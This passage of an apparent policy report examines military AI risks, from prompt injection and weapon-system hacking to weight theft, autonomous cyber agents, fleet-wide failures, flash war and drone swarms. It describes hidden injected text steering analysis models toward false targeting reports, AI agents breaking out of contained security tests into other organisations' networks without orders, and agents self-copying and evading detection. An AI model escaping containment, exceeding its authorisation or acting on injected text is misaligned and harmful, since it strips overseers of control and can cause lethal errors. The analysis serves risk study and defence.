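The likely result of prompt injection is a false report, and then a wrong target if a person approves it. An injected sentence can't launch a missile unless somebody has given the model control of one. But Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reporting that the US used Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran, so language models are already used close to targeting decisions. No enemy is publicly confirmed to have caused a strike through prompt injection. The false report about the Chinese ship shows that a wrong answer can spread far even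 when nobody planted it.

Armies have long tried to fool each other's analysts with forged documents. Prompt injection differs from forgery because the text doesn't have to convince a person, so it may be hidden in white letters on a white page or in a part of the file that human readers never open. The same sentence may also work on every copy of the model, whereas a forged letter has to fool each analyst separately. Analysts can remove much of this advantage by checking every important claim against the original document themselves instead of asking the same model to check it.

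### What weapon tests have found

In 2018 GAO reviewed cybersecurity tests of American weapons under development. Using fairly simple tools, testers took control of systems and mostly went undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications, HSToday reported. Program officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. In some tests the system raised an alarm about the simulated intruders, but its operators ignored it. "Warnings were so common that operators were desensitized to them," GAO wrote, as quoted by The Intercept.

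GAO thought the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of its weapons' weaknesses, because it hadn't tested every program and its tests left out some kinds of threat. That was a fair warning, but testers who took control of a system couldn't necessarily have fired it. They also examined weapons in general, not AI, and many of those weapons have changed since.

In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive enemy action. It found 6 survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly survivable, with cyber weaknesses as the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, it had found only 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable. The higher share in 2025 is weak evidence of improvement, because the office tests different systems each year and 12 is a small sample. If each of the 12 had a 30% chance of passing, at least 6 would pass about 12% of the time.

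Programs are also putting off their security tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer of the Pentagon's major programs completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than a year earlier. Among programs on a faster development route, 4 of 19 had done or planned the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. The program for a new B-52 radar plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts, when any flaws they reveal will be harder to fix.

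GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff cuts since May 2025 reduced DOT&E's ability to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Some of the remaining staff now cover kinds of warfare they don't know well, and they told GAO that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. If DOT&E's report next year lists fewer weaknesses, that could be because the office checked less thoroughly.

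Methods for testing AI itself are still at an early stage. DOT&E spent part of the 2025 fiscal year developing them, with three working groups and an event that paired AI tools for attack and defence. DARPA's SABER program is building a team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones that the US could deploy within one to three years. AFCEA, an association for military communications, described a schedule of four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises. DARPA's public descriptions of the program give its aims but no findings. According to DARPA, program manager Nathaniel Bastian said that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield." For example, a painted pattern might fail on its own but work once jamming has disabled a second sensor.

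### How AI makes attacks cheaper

A break-in usually takes many steps. An attacker finds a way into one computer, collects passwords, moves to other machines and eventually reaches the one that controls something valuable. If he has to complete ten steps and has an 80% chance of success at each, his chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per step, it is about 60%. A tool that makes each step somewhat more reliable can therefore make the whole break-in much more likely to succeed.

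AI also makes it easier to try again. With an 11% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A human team might need months for 20 attempts, while software can run them at the same time. But if the defenders notice one failed attempt in five and then shut the attacker out for good, his overall chance falls to about 38%, however many attempts he plans. Operators who have learned to ignore warnings lose most of that protection.

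Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in 2026, citing cybersecurity risks. The US National Security Agency reportedly has access to it, according to The Record. Defenders can also use such models to find holes in their own code before an enemy does. DOT&E wants AI-enhanced tools for the teams that attack American networks in exercises. Finding flaws quickly helps defenders less if they take months to install the patches.

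An AI model's skill at breaking into office networks doesn't transfer directly to weapons. A missile may have no network connection, run on unusual hardware and use software that was never public, so the model's training data will include few similar examples. AI can't physically enter a control station, but it can help write an email that persuades someone to let an attacker in. For now, easier hacking probably threatens weapons less than the computers around them, which hold target lists, maintenance data, software updates and passwords.

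### What a mass-casualty hack would require

An attacker can disable a weapon more easily than redirect it. A jammer only has to interrupt one of the things a drone needs, while a hijacker has to keep all of them working and also replace the commands. Attackers also have less reason to redirect a weapon. A country under attack wants the missile to miss, and a spy wants to stay hidden. A state that wants to kill many people usually has its own missiles, which are more reliable than hijacked ones.

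Attackers may have taken over weapons more often than the public record suggests. Armies have reasons to hide a successful takeover, and the victim may mistake one for a malfunction, as the dispute over the RQ-170 drone shows. Still, dozens of deaths would be hard to hide completely, and no hacker is confirmed to have killed that many people by taking over another country's weapon.

To cause them in that way, an attacker would need several things at once:

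- The weapon is armed, and either its warhead is large or he controls many weapons.
- He can influence where it strikes, not only whether it works.
- Many people are at that place when it arrives.
- Safety locks, operators and other defences don't stop it in time.

If each of the four conditions held independently in one intrusion out of ten, all four would hold in one out of 10,000. This estimate fits an opportunist who breaks into a random system, but it understates the risk of a planned attack, because a capable attacker chooses the weapon and the moment. Such an attacker might wait inside a network for a year until an exercise puts live warheads near a crowd.

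Diverting drones can also kill many people whom nobody targeted. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country's spoofing network diverts 1,000 attack drones in a year, and 2% of the ground where they come down has an occupied building on it. About 20 drones would hit such buildings, and if each killed two people, 40 would die. The defenders might have saved far more people at the original targets, but they should still look at where diverted weapons land.

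The most plausible way to cause mass casualties by hacking is to corrupt the data that the military uses to identify targets. An attacker could change a record in a targeting database, or plant a document that leads software to change it, and the army would then authorise and carry out the strike with its own weapons. The attacker would need no command keys and no knowledge of missiles. At Minab, one outdated entry was enough to cause such a strike without any hacking. In air defence, a false track or a suppressed identification signal could lead forces to mistake an airliner for a hostile aircraft and shoot it down, as the crew of the Vincennes mistakenly did.

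An attacker who takes this route has to know or guess which records planners will use, and the false entry has to get past any reviewer who checks it against a recent photograph. But a military leaves the easier route open if it encrypts its missiles' commands but lets hundreds of people edit its target files without recording who changed what.

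## What happens when military software or AI models are stolen

An army can stop a hacker by repairing or grounding the weapon, but this doesn't stop a thief who has copied its software. The army may not notice the theft, because its original still works. The thief can use the copy against anyone, sell it or publish it, and nobody can recall the copies.

The best-documented case is a hacking tool that leaked in 2017 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service. It contained no AI, but it shows how fast stolen government software can spread and how little its owner can then do about it.

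### One stolen tool and two worldwide attacks

The NSA built EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Fortune (2017) reported that a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it online with other tools. EternalBlue let an attacker run a program on someone else's computer without the user clicking on anything, so a malicious program could use it to copy itself from one machine to the next. Within eleven weeks of its publication in April 2017, hackers had used it in two worldwide attacks.

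The WannaCry attack on 12 May locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. It might have spread much further, but the program had a kill switch that stopped it if it got an answer from a certain web address, and a security researcher set up that address the same evening. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

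NotPetya followed on 27 June. Fortune (2018) reported that the US and Britain blamed Russia, which denied it and noted that Russian computers had been infected too. The shipping company Maersk said it had to spend up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates that the attack cost up to $10 billion worldwide. NotPetya also spread using passwords it found on infected machines, so the NSA's tool accounts for only part of that damage.

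Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, written days after WannaCry, compared the leak of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The leak was worse in one respect, because any number of people can use the same software, while a missile explodes only once. But the leaked software was easier to defend against than a missile. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw on 14 March, 59 days before WannaCry, and computers that had installed it were safe from EternalBlue.

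Every organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) that the WannaCry attack infected was running unpatched or outdated Windows. Before the attack, the NHS's technology body had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the National Audit Office reports that none passed.

### Did the attacks kill anyone?

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts and locked 34 of them out of devices. The NHS estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, but nobody recorded how many patients.

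*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to check whether deaths rose. English emergency departments recorded 310 deaths in the week of the attack and 360 in the week before. Infected hospitals did no worse than the others on this measure, but they admitted about 6% fewer patients. The comparison leaves out anyone who died on a ward, or who died later because of a delayed diagnosis. At least 139 appointments for people with possible cancer were cancelled.

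However, in a later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues (2023) found that trusts affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher for 2017, and they called for further investigation. The attack is unlikely to have caused this. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, deaths would have had to be nearly five times the normal number for a week to raise the whole year's figure by 7%. More probably, hospitals that neglected their computers also had other problems, although the study did allow for staffing, crowding and poverty.

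Evidence from other attacks suggests that locking a hospital's computers can kill patients. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose by 0.77 percentage points in one comparison and 1.2 in another. The version published in 2026 puts the relative increase at 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

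At the lower figure, an attack that hit hospitals with 5,000 such patients would cause about 39 extra deaths, enough to count as a mass-casualty failure. Doctors could not tell which patients had died because of the attack. But McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, and their first estimate was only marginally significant.

NotPetya also hit hospitals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) alleges that the Heritage Valley health system in Pennsylvania could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week. The department called this a threat to public health but did not allege any deaths. The NSA leak contributed to billions of dollars of damage and dangerous conditions in hospitals, but nobody has confirmed that it killed dozens of people.

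### Stolen model weights

Stolen model weights keep working for anyone with enough computing power, whereas a stolen hacking tool loses much of its value once people repair the flaw it exploits. An AI company can block a customer who asks for help with an attack, but it has no way to block a thief who runs the model himself. The thief can also retrain the model to comply with dangerous requests that it was trained to refuse.

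A large model's size gives some protection against theft because the weights take time to copy. One trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes more than nine days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Small models don't get this protection. Under the same limit, a drone's recognition network with 50 million weights could be copied in 40 seconds.

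RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five levels of security, according to the attackers a company could expect to stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who spend little effort on any one target
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' top-priority operations

RAND expected protection against the strongest attackers to take years of further investment. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had tightened security around a new model's weights, mainly against non-state attackers, but did not claim it could keep out a determined state. Companies reveal few details of their defences because doing so would help thieves, so outsiders can't readily tell what level of security any of them had reached by 2026.

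In the best-known leak of an AI model, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted them online within about a week. LLaMA wasn't a military model, but a military model can leak the same way when it is shared. If an army runs a company's model on its own secure network, the weights are stored in at least two places, and a thief can target whichever is easier to steal from.

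A thief who steals a targeting model's weights has a program that labels images, and he must supply his own cameras and weapons to attack anyone with it. The more immediate danger is that he learns what the model gets wrong. He can use the weights to calculate an adversarial pattern, a change to the image that will fool the model, whereas an attacker without them needs many trials or a similar model to practise on.

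### Captured drones

Drones are much easier to steal than model weights in a data centre, because armies fly them towards the enemy. Some crash or land intact after jamming, and whoever picks one up gets the software along with the airframe, the cameras and perhaps an unexploded warhead.

Copying a captured drone takes a long time. Iran captured an American RQ-170 in 2011, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that appeared to be modelled on it. Iran needed engineers, engines and a factory to build that drone. The software on a captured drone may take only minutes to copy if the memory isn't encrypted. Encryption makes this harder, but a drone that flies without a radio link has to unlock its own software, so it must carry the key. Designers can store the key in a chip that erases it when somebody opens the case. They can also give each drone a different key for its commands, so that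 capturing one doesn't let the enemy send orders to the rest.

A single drone can kill only as many people as its warhead allows. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a physical weapon outside its owner's control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They compare one rogue weapon to an industrial accident. Thieves face the same limits unless they capture many drones or can build their own and load the stolen software onto them.

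### AI agents built for cyberattack

Dubber and Lazar are more worried about software that has no such limits. A military AI cyber agent, as they define it, is an AI system that plans and carries out cyberattacks with no human involvement. They argue that one could cause a catastrophe in four steps:

1. States want to be able to threaten each other's power, water and fuel supplies, so they will design agents to attack these. Fear of falling behind will push them to use the agents before testing them properly.
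2. AI tools can already help with every stage of a cyberattack, from choosing a victim to hiding in its network. What remains is mostly to combine them.
3. An agent needs no fuel or ammunition, and it can copy itself to other computers or spread parts of itself across many machines.
4. If its owner loses control, defenders have to find every copy, because any that remain can start again.

Dubber and Lazar cite the Shadow Brokers leak as a precedent for losing control of military AI agents through theft, and they warn governments not to hand such agents to proxy groups. They add that someone could rebuild an agent from its weights alone. This is doubtful, because they describe an agent as several models plus the networking tools and code that connect them. Still, a skilled thief could probably write the missing code, perhaps with the stolen model's help.

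One objection is that such agents would be too fragile, because AI models make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and defenders can feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to understand than battlefields, since every packet of data follows a fixed format and carries a label. By their figures, WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt. This is a good answer for spreading, but damaging a power station is harder because the agent must understand unusual equipment that may differ between plants. Dubber and Lazar themselves recommend decoy networks to trap agents, which would work only if agents are fairly easy to fool.

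Critics also say that defenders would notice an agent, because copying a large model creates heavy network traffic. Dubber and Lazar cite several breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. An agent could also install full copies only on powerful idle computers and leave tiny programs elsewhere to fetch them later. But an agent has to keep running, whereas those thieves only had to get data out. A large model uses expensive chips that somebody pays for, and if its parts are on different continents, they must exchange data constantly. Dubber and Lazar accept that this would slow an agent down and make it harder to hide, but they expect engineers to solve the problem within a few years.

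When they wrote, no public evidence showed that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they considered independent decision-making the weakest part of the technology. Events in 2026 have weakened the objection that such agents are fragile. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests that should have kept them contained. No thief was involved, and the companies had not ordered the break-ins.

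These incidents show that containment can fail at companies with strong reasons to maintain it, and that agents can get into real networks. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because the agents ran on their developers' computers and the developers could switch them off. In OpenAI's case, the victim also disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers, which suggests that defenders can notice an agent even when its owner doesn't.

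Dubber and Lazar also don't estimate how many people an attack on infrastructure would kill, though they put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of their scale for "catastrophic" events. Long power cuts can be deadly. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off electricity to millions of homes in Texas, and the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold. An agent that caused a similar blackout in freezing weather could cause a mass-casualty failure. To kill as many people as the tsunami, it would have to keep power or water off across a much larger area while engineers tried to restore them by hand.

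Expert opinion doesn't settle how likely this is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at more than 10% over five years, even with practical countermeasures. But a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, and the category included biological weapons. Without new countermeasures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely by 2030, so the figures are probably more useful for ranking the risks than for forecasting them.

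### What a thief still lacks

Each kind of theft leaves the thief short of something, and gives the owner a different way to respond.

| Stolen item | What the thief still needs | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool | Computers with the flaw | Help to get the flaw repaired |
| Weights of a large model | Powerful computers and skilled staff | Warn others, but not disable the copy |
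| Captured drone | Explosives, spare parts and command keys | Change the keys and retrain the model |
| Cyberattack agent | Computing power and a way into each target | Repair the flaws it uses and hunt for copies |

These gaps are often large. To run the trillion-weight model described above, a thief would need at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A missile's guidance program is little use without the missile itself, and a thief who steals both may still lack the codes that arm the missile. He would also need people trained to launch, repair and aim the weapon, which in an army takes a whole crew.

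A hostile state can fill most of these gaps, but it usually has missiles and hackers of its own, so theft mainly saves it time. An armed group or a criminal gang would gain more from a stolen weapon but is less able to use it. That limits the danger only while the thief keeps what it stole. The Shadow Brokers published the tool used in WannaCry and NotPetya, and other people had the skills and the motive to use it. Nobody has shown that the Shadow Brokers carried out either attack.

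## How one fault can reach a whole fleet

WannaCry spread so far because many thousands of computers ran Windows with the same flaw. Armies also buy weapons in large batches that run the same software, so a fault found in one weapon is often present in all of them. Shared faults don't necessarily raise the average number of accidents, but they make it far more likely that many weapons will fail at once.

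### A thousand drones

Suppose an army flies 1,000 identical drones on each mission, and each drone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong people. On average, one drone per mission will do so.

Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 0.001 chance of failing, and the faults are independent, so one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that exactly k drones fail is the number of ways to pick k drones out of 1,000, times 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 1,000 gives the chance that at least 10 drones fail, which is about one in ten million.

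Now suppose that a tenth of each drone's fault probability comes from something all the drones share, such as a bad update. The calculation changes as follows:

- Chance that the shared cause makes the whole fleet fail: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.
- Chance that a given drone fails for its own reasons: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009.
- Average number of failures per mission: (1,000 × 0.0009) + (1,000 × 0.0001) = 1.

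The average hasn't changed, but a failure of ten or more drones is now over 900 times as likely, and such a failure will usually involve all 1,000. An army that tracks only accidents per flight could easily miss the danger. Even after 1,000 missions, it would have about a 90% chance of never having seen a fleet-wide failure.

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes many units fail together. This section uses the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s because backup equipment protects a plant only if the backups don't all fail together. Beta (β) is the share of a unit's fault probability that comes from shared causes. If the total fault probability is p, shared causes contribute β × p and independent causes contribute (1 − β) × p.

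The model assumes that all units are identical, that a shared cause makes every unit fail at the same time, and that all other faults are independent. Those assumptions suit three pumps in one room better than 1,000 drones along a front. For example, a fault triggered only by snow won't affect drones over bare ground. But a shared fault that affected 5% of the fleet would still make 50 drones target the wrong people.

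Nobody has published a β for armed drones. Engineers often assume a few per cent for safety equipment in factories. The table shows how the result for the 1,000 drones depends on β, with an average of one failure per mission in every row.

| Share of fault probability from common causes (β) | Chance that ten or more drones fail on one mission |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 5 million |
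| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If β is above about 0.01%, shared causes account for most of the risk of a large failure, so an army doesn't need to know β precisely. Software probably has a higher β than machinery, because copies of a program generally make the same mistake when they receive the same input, while motors wear out one at a time.

Fighter jets have already failed in this way. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes eight American F-22s on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, a software fault that testing had missed shut down all their onboard computers. If each jet had had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of such a shutdown, the chance of all eight failing together would have been one in a trillion trillion.

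Scharre argues that people protect an army against such failures because they differ from one another, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is less true when people rely on one source instead of judging for themselves what they see. At Minab, reviewers with different jobs approved the same wrong target because they all depended on one outdated record.

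### How far a fault gets before someone stops it

The number of deaths also depends on what the weapons can do before anyone intervenes. Scharre calls this "damage potential" and compares weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to attack radars.

A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. If it hits the wrong object, the operator can stop firing more. A Harpy is a small drone that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but the operator may be unable to recall others already in the air. A reusable autonomous drone, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could carry several missiles, stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

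If 100 of each weapon had the same fault, an operator firing HARMs one by one might hit one wrong target before stopping. A hundred Harpies already in flight could hit 100 wrong targets, and a hundred drones with four missiles each could hit 400.

### Two failures in civilian software

On 19 July 2024 an update from the American security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update specified which signs of an attack the company's software should look for. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update, which had 21 input fields, and the software, which expected 20. As a result, the software read past the end of the data into the wrong part of the computer's memory.

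Earlier updates had worked because none had required the software to check the 21st field. SC Media reports that CrowdStrike had no test for an update that did. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online ten days later.

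An army that sent one faulty file to all its drones could have the same problem. But the computers all crashed on the same file, whereas drones look at different scenes, so a fault in recognising targets might affect only some of them. The computers also stopped working, and a drone that stops working usually kills nobody. A mass-casualty failure requires a fault that makes drones choose the wrong targets but leaves them able to fly and attack, and few bugs do that. Soldiers may also load updates by hand, which slows the spread of a bad one.

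On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused the trading firm Knight Capital's system to keep trading when it should have stopped. While processing 212 small customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second, according to *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, a ruling by the US stock market regulator, the SEC. Knight lost more than $460 million, Courthouse News reports.

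The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. A technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. Programmers had also moved the feature that signaled the old code to stop and never retested it, as Sharon Feldman explains in her summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

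The fault therefore began on a single server. Knight's staff then tried to fix it by removing the new code from the servers that had it, but this made the old code run on those servers too. A commander who doesn't understand why drones are attacking the wrong people could make things worse in the same way.

The comparison with Knight fits targeting software better than it fits a single drone, which would run out of ammunition before it could repeat a mistake 4 million times. A program that assigns targets to a whole army can keep making the same mistake for as long as any unit still has ammunition and follows its instructions. Nobody can undo a strike, whereas Knight could sell the unwanted shares at a loss.

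### Flash war

Knight's software reacted to its own faulty count, but automated systems can also react to each other. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10% within minutes. Regulators first blamed a program that made a huge sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and other firms' programs that reacted to it. Researchers have disputed that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

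In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. Suppose two hostile countries patrol the same strait with armed drones that may defend themselves:

1. A navigation error brings one country's drone too close to the other's.
2. The second drone's software classifies the approach as a threat and jams the first.
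3. The first drone's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and fires.
4. Drones nearby receive reports of the shot and fire too.

If each reaction takes two seconds and a commander needs three minutes to understand what is happening, the software has time for 90 reactions. Each rule may look sensible to the people who wrote it, but neither country can test the two sets of rules together, because neither will show its software to the enemy.

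Whether a clash grows depends on how many further shots each shot provokes, not on speed alone. If the average is 0.8, the fighting dies out after about five shots in total. If it is 1.5, the tenth round of replies alone has about 58 shots. Speed determines whether those ten rounds take 20 seconds or a week, and so whether anyone has time to stop them.

No regulator can halt both sides of a battle the way exchanges can halt trading. After the crash of 2010, American regulators introduced more "circuit breakers", which halt trading if a price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015, exchanges used them more than 1,000 times.

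Peter Eckersley, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, considered accidental fights between automated systems the greatest danger of military AI, according to ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*. Denise Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that people could end up watching an escalation they started but can't control. Neither source cites a case where this has happened, and none is known.

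Several things could also keep a flash clash from becoming a war. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour needs three minutes to cover five kilometres, so a commander has far more time to react than a trading program allows. Drones also run out of ammunition, and a government still has to decide what to do after the first fight. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that it may respond mildly if it has lost only machines. The danger is greater with missiles, which can cross 100 kilometres in under two minutes, and greatest if the clash sets off a nuclear alarm.

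### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will always have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex too, but people usually have time to fix a mistake in one department before it causes trouble elsewhere.

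Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the reactor core partly melted in 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag covered its warning light. Another valve opened to release pressure, as it should, but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and 2 hours 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

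High-reliability theory is more optimistic. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. Some of the organisations they studied ran complex, tightly coupled technology with remarkably few serious accidents. Their staff expected things to go wrong, trained constantly, reported small mistakes and let whoever saw a danger act on it. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

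The two theories disagree about how far good practice can lower the accident rate. If Perrow means only that an accident will happen sooner or later, his claim is true but not very informative. A fleet with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per mission has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 missions. If good practice cuts the risk per mission to one in a million, that chance falls to 1%, and the fleet may be retired before a disaster happens.

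Software gives some support to each. Scharre reports that NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code by having teams of engineers review them. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, too many for that method. Rigorous testing elsewhere has left 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the F-35. Most would be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones were harmful.

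Perrow's pessimism seems better founded for fleets of autonomous weapons. A carrier crew becomes skilled by repeating the same operations thousands of times, and its members can see the deck and stop the work. An autonomous fleet may meet a new enemy tactic on its first day, with nobody able to intervene. The enemy is also looking for the combination of failures that the fleet's designers missed. High-reliability theory is more useful for decision-support systems, because an army can train the people who use them and give them the authority to stop a strike.

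*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) applies Perrow's idea to AI in power grids and other civilian infrastructure. It proposes letting software act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing a grid within milliseconds, but requiring human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure. That division is harder to make with weapons, because a decision to shoot at an approaching aircraft can be urgent and can also kill everyone aboard.

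### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that pursue a shared goal and change their behaviour by communicating with each other. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study published by the US Air Force, Zachary Kallenborn (2020) distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", which people coordinate themselves or program in advance. He argues that armed swarms count as weapons of mass destruction if they move and choose targets without human control.

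There is no agreed definition to settle the matter. Kallenborn cites a count of 20 definitions within the US government alone. He therefore asks why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from others, and checks whether the reasons apply to swarms:

- **Harm.** These weapons can kill huge numbers of people. Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold, because its owner can add more drones.
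- **Morality.** These weapons can't reliably spare civilians. He thinks autonomous swarms can't either, because software may not be able to tell a rifle from a rake, or a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle.
- **Method.** These weapons kill by radiation, disease or poison. Swarms use ordinary bullets and explosives, so he accepts that this reason doesn't apply.

The argument about harm also applies to rifles and artillery, because an army can pass any threshold if it uses enough of them. A swarm might differ in that a few people could launch it, whereas each rifle needs a soldier. The moral argument depends on where the swarm is and how good its software is. Image models have improved since 2020, but recognising a rifle still doesn't show whether the man holding it is trying to surrender. Kallenborn himself expects the problem to be smaller over open sea, where there are few civilians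 and warships look distinctive.

**Payload** is a more practical objection. Kallenborn's example is 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, but that is about twice as many aircraft as the US Air Force has. Small drones are cheaper but carry much less. If 10,000 of them attacked a crowd, 20% got through and each of those killed one person, 2,000 people would die. At that rate, it would take at least 450,000 small drones to kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, which killed at least 90,000 by Kallenborn's figures.

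**Logistics** also limit the size of a swarm. Attackers have to charge, arm and transport the drones. At five minutes each, preparing 10,000 would take more than 800 hours of work, or about one eight-hour day for 100 people. Small drones have a short range, so attackers must get them close to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them at Russian air bases, after about a year and a half of planning. Ukraine said each drone had its own operator, which would make them drones en masse in Kallenborn's terms.

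Defences against drones are also more varied than those against nuclear or chemical weapons. Kallenborn lists nets, guns, jamming, lasers and microwaves, and cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market. He thinks swarms can still do harm despite these defences. In one model he cites, eight drones attacking an American destroyer hit it about four times, though jamming could reduce that number considerably. Civilians in a crowd would have almost no protection.

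Kallenborn expects swarms to be effective against infantry and crowds, but less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent. His War on the Rocks article *In Defense of 'WMD'* acknowledges critics who say the term made Iraq's supposed chemical weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Calling small drones WMD could mislead people in the same way, although a swarm could still kill dozens of people or more.

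Swarms bring a risk of accidents that separate drones don't have, because one drone's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose each of a swarm's 100 scouts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a false target on a mission, and the scouts make mistakes independently. If the armed drones attack after any single report, the chance of a false attack is about 9.5%. If they wait for a second scout's report, it falls to at most 0.5%. But scouts that run the same model are unlikely to err independently, so the real chance with two reports would probably be higher than 0.5%.

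## False alarms, AI and nuclear weapons

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems gave several false warnings of nuclear attack. Nobody fired, because the people who received the warnings looked for other evidence before believing them. The faults were in ordinary computers and sensors, but AI could now take over some of this work.

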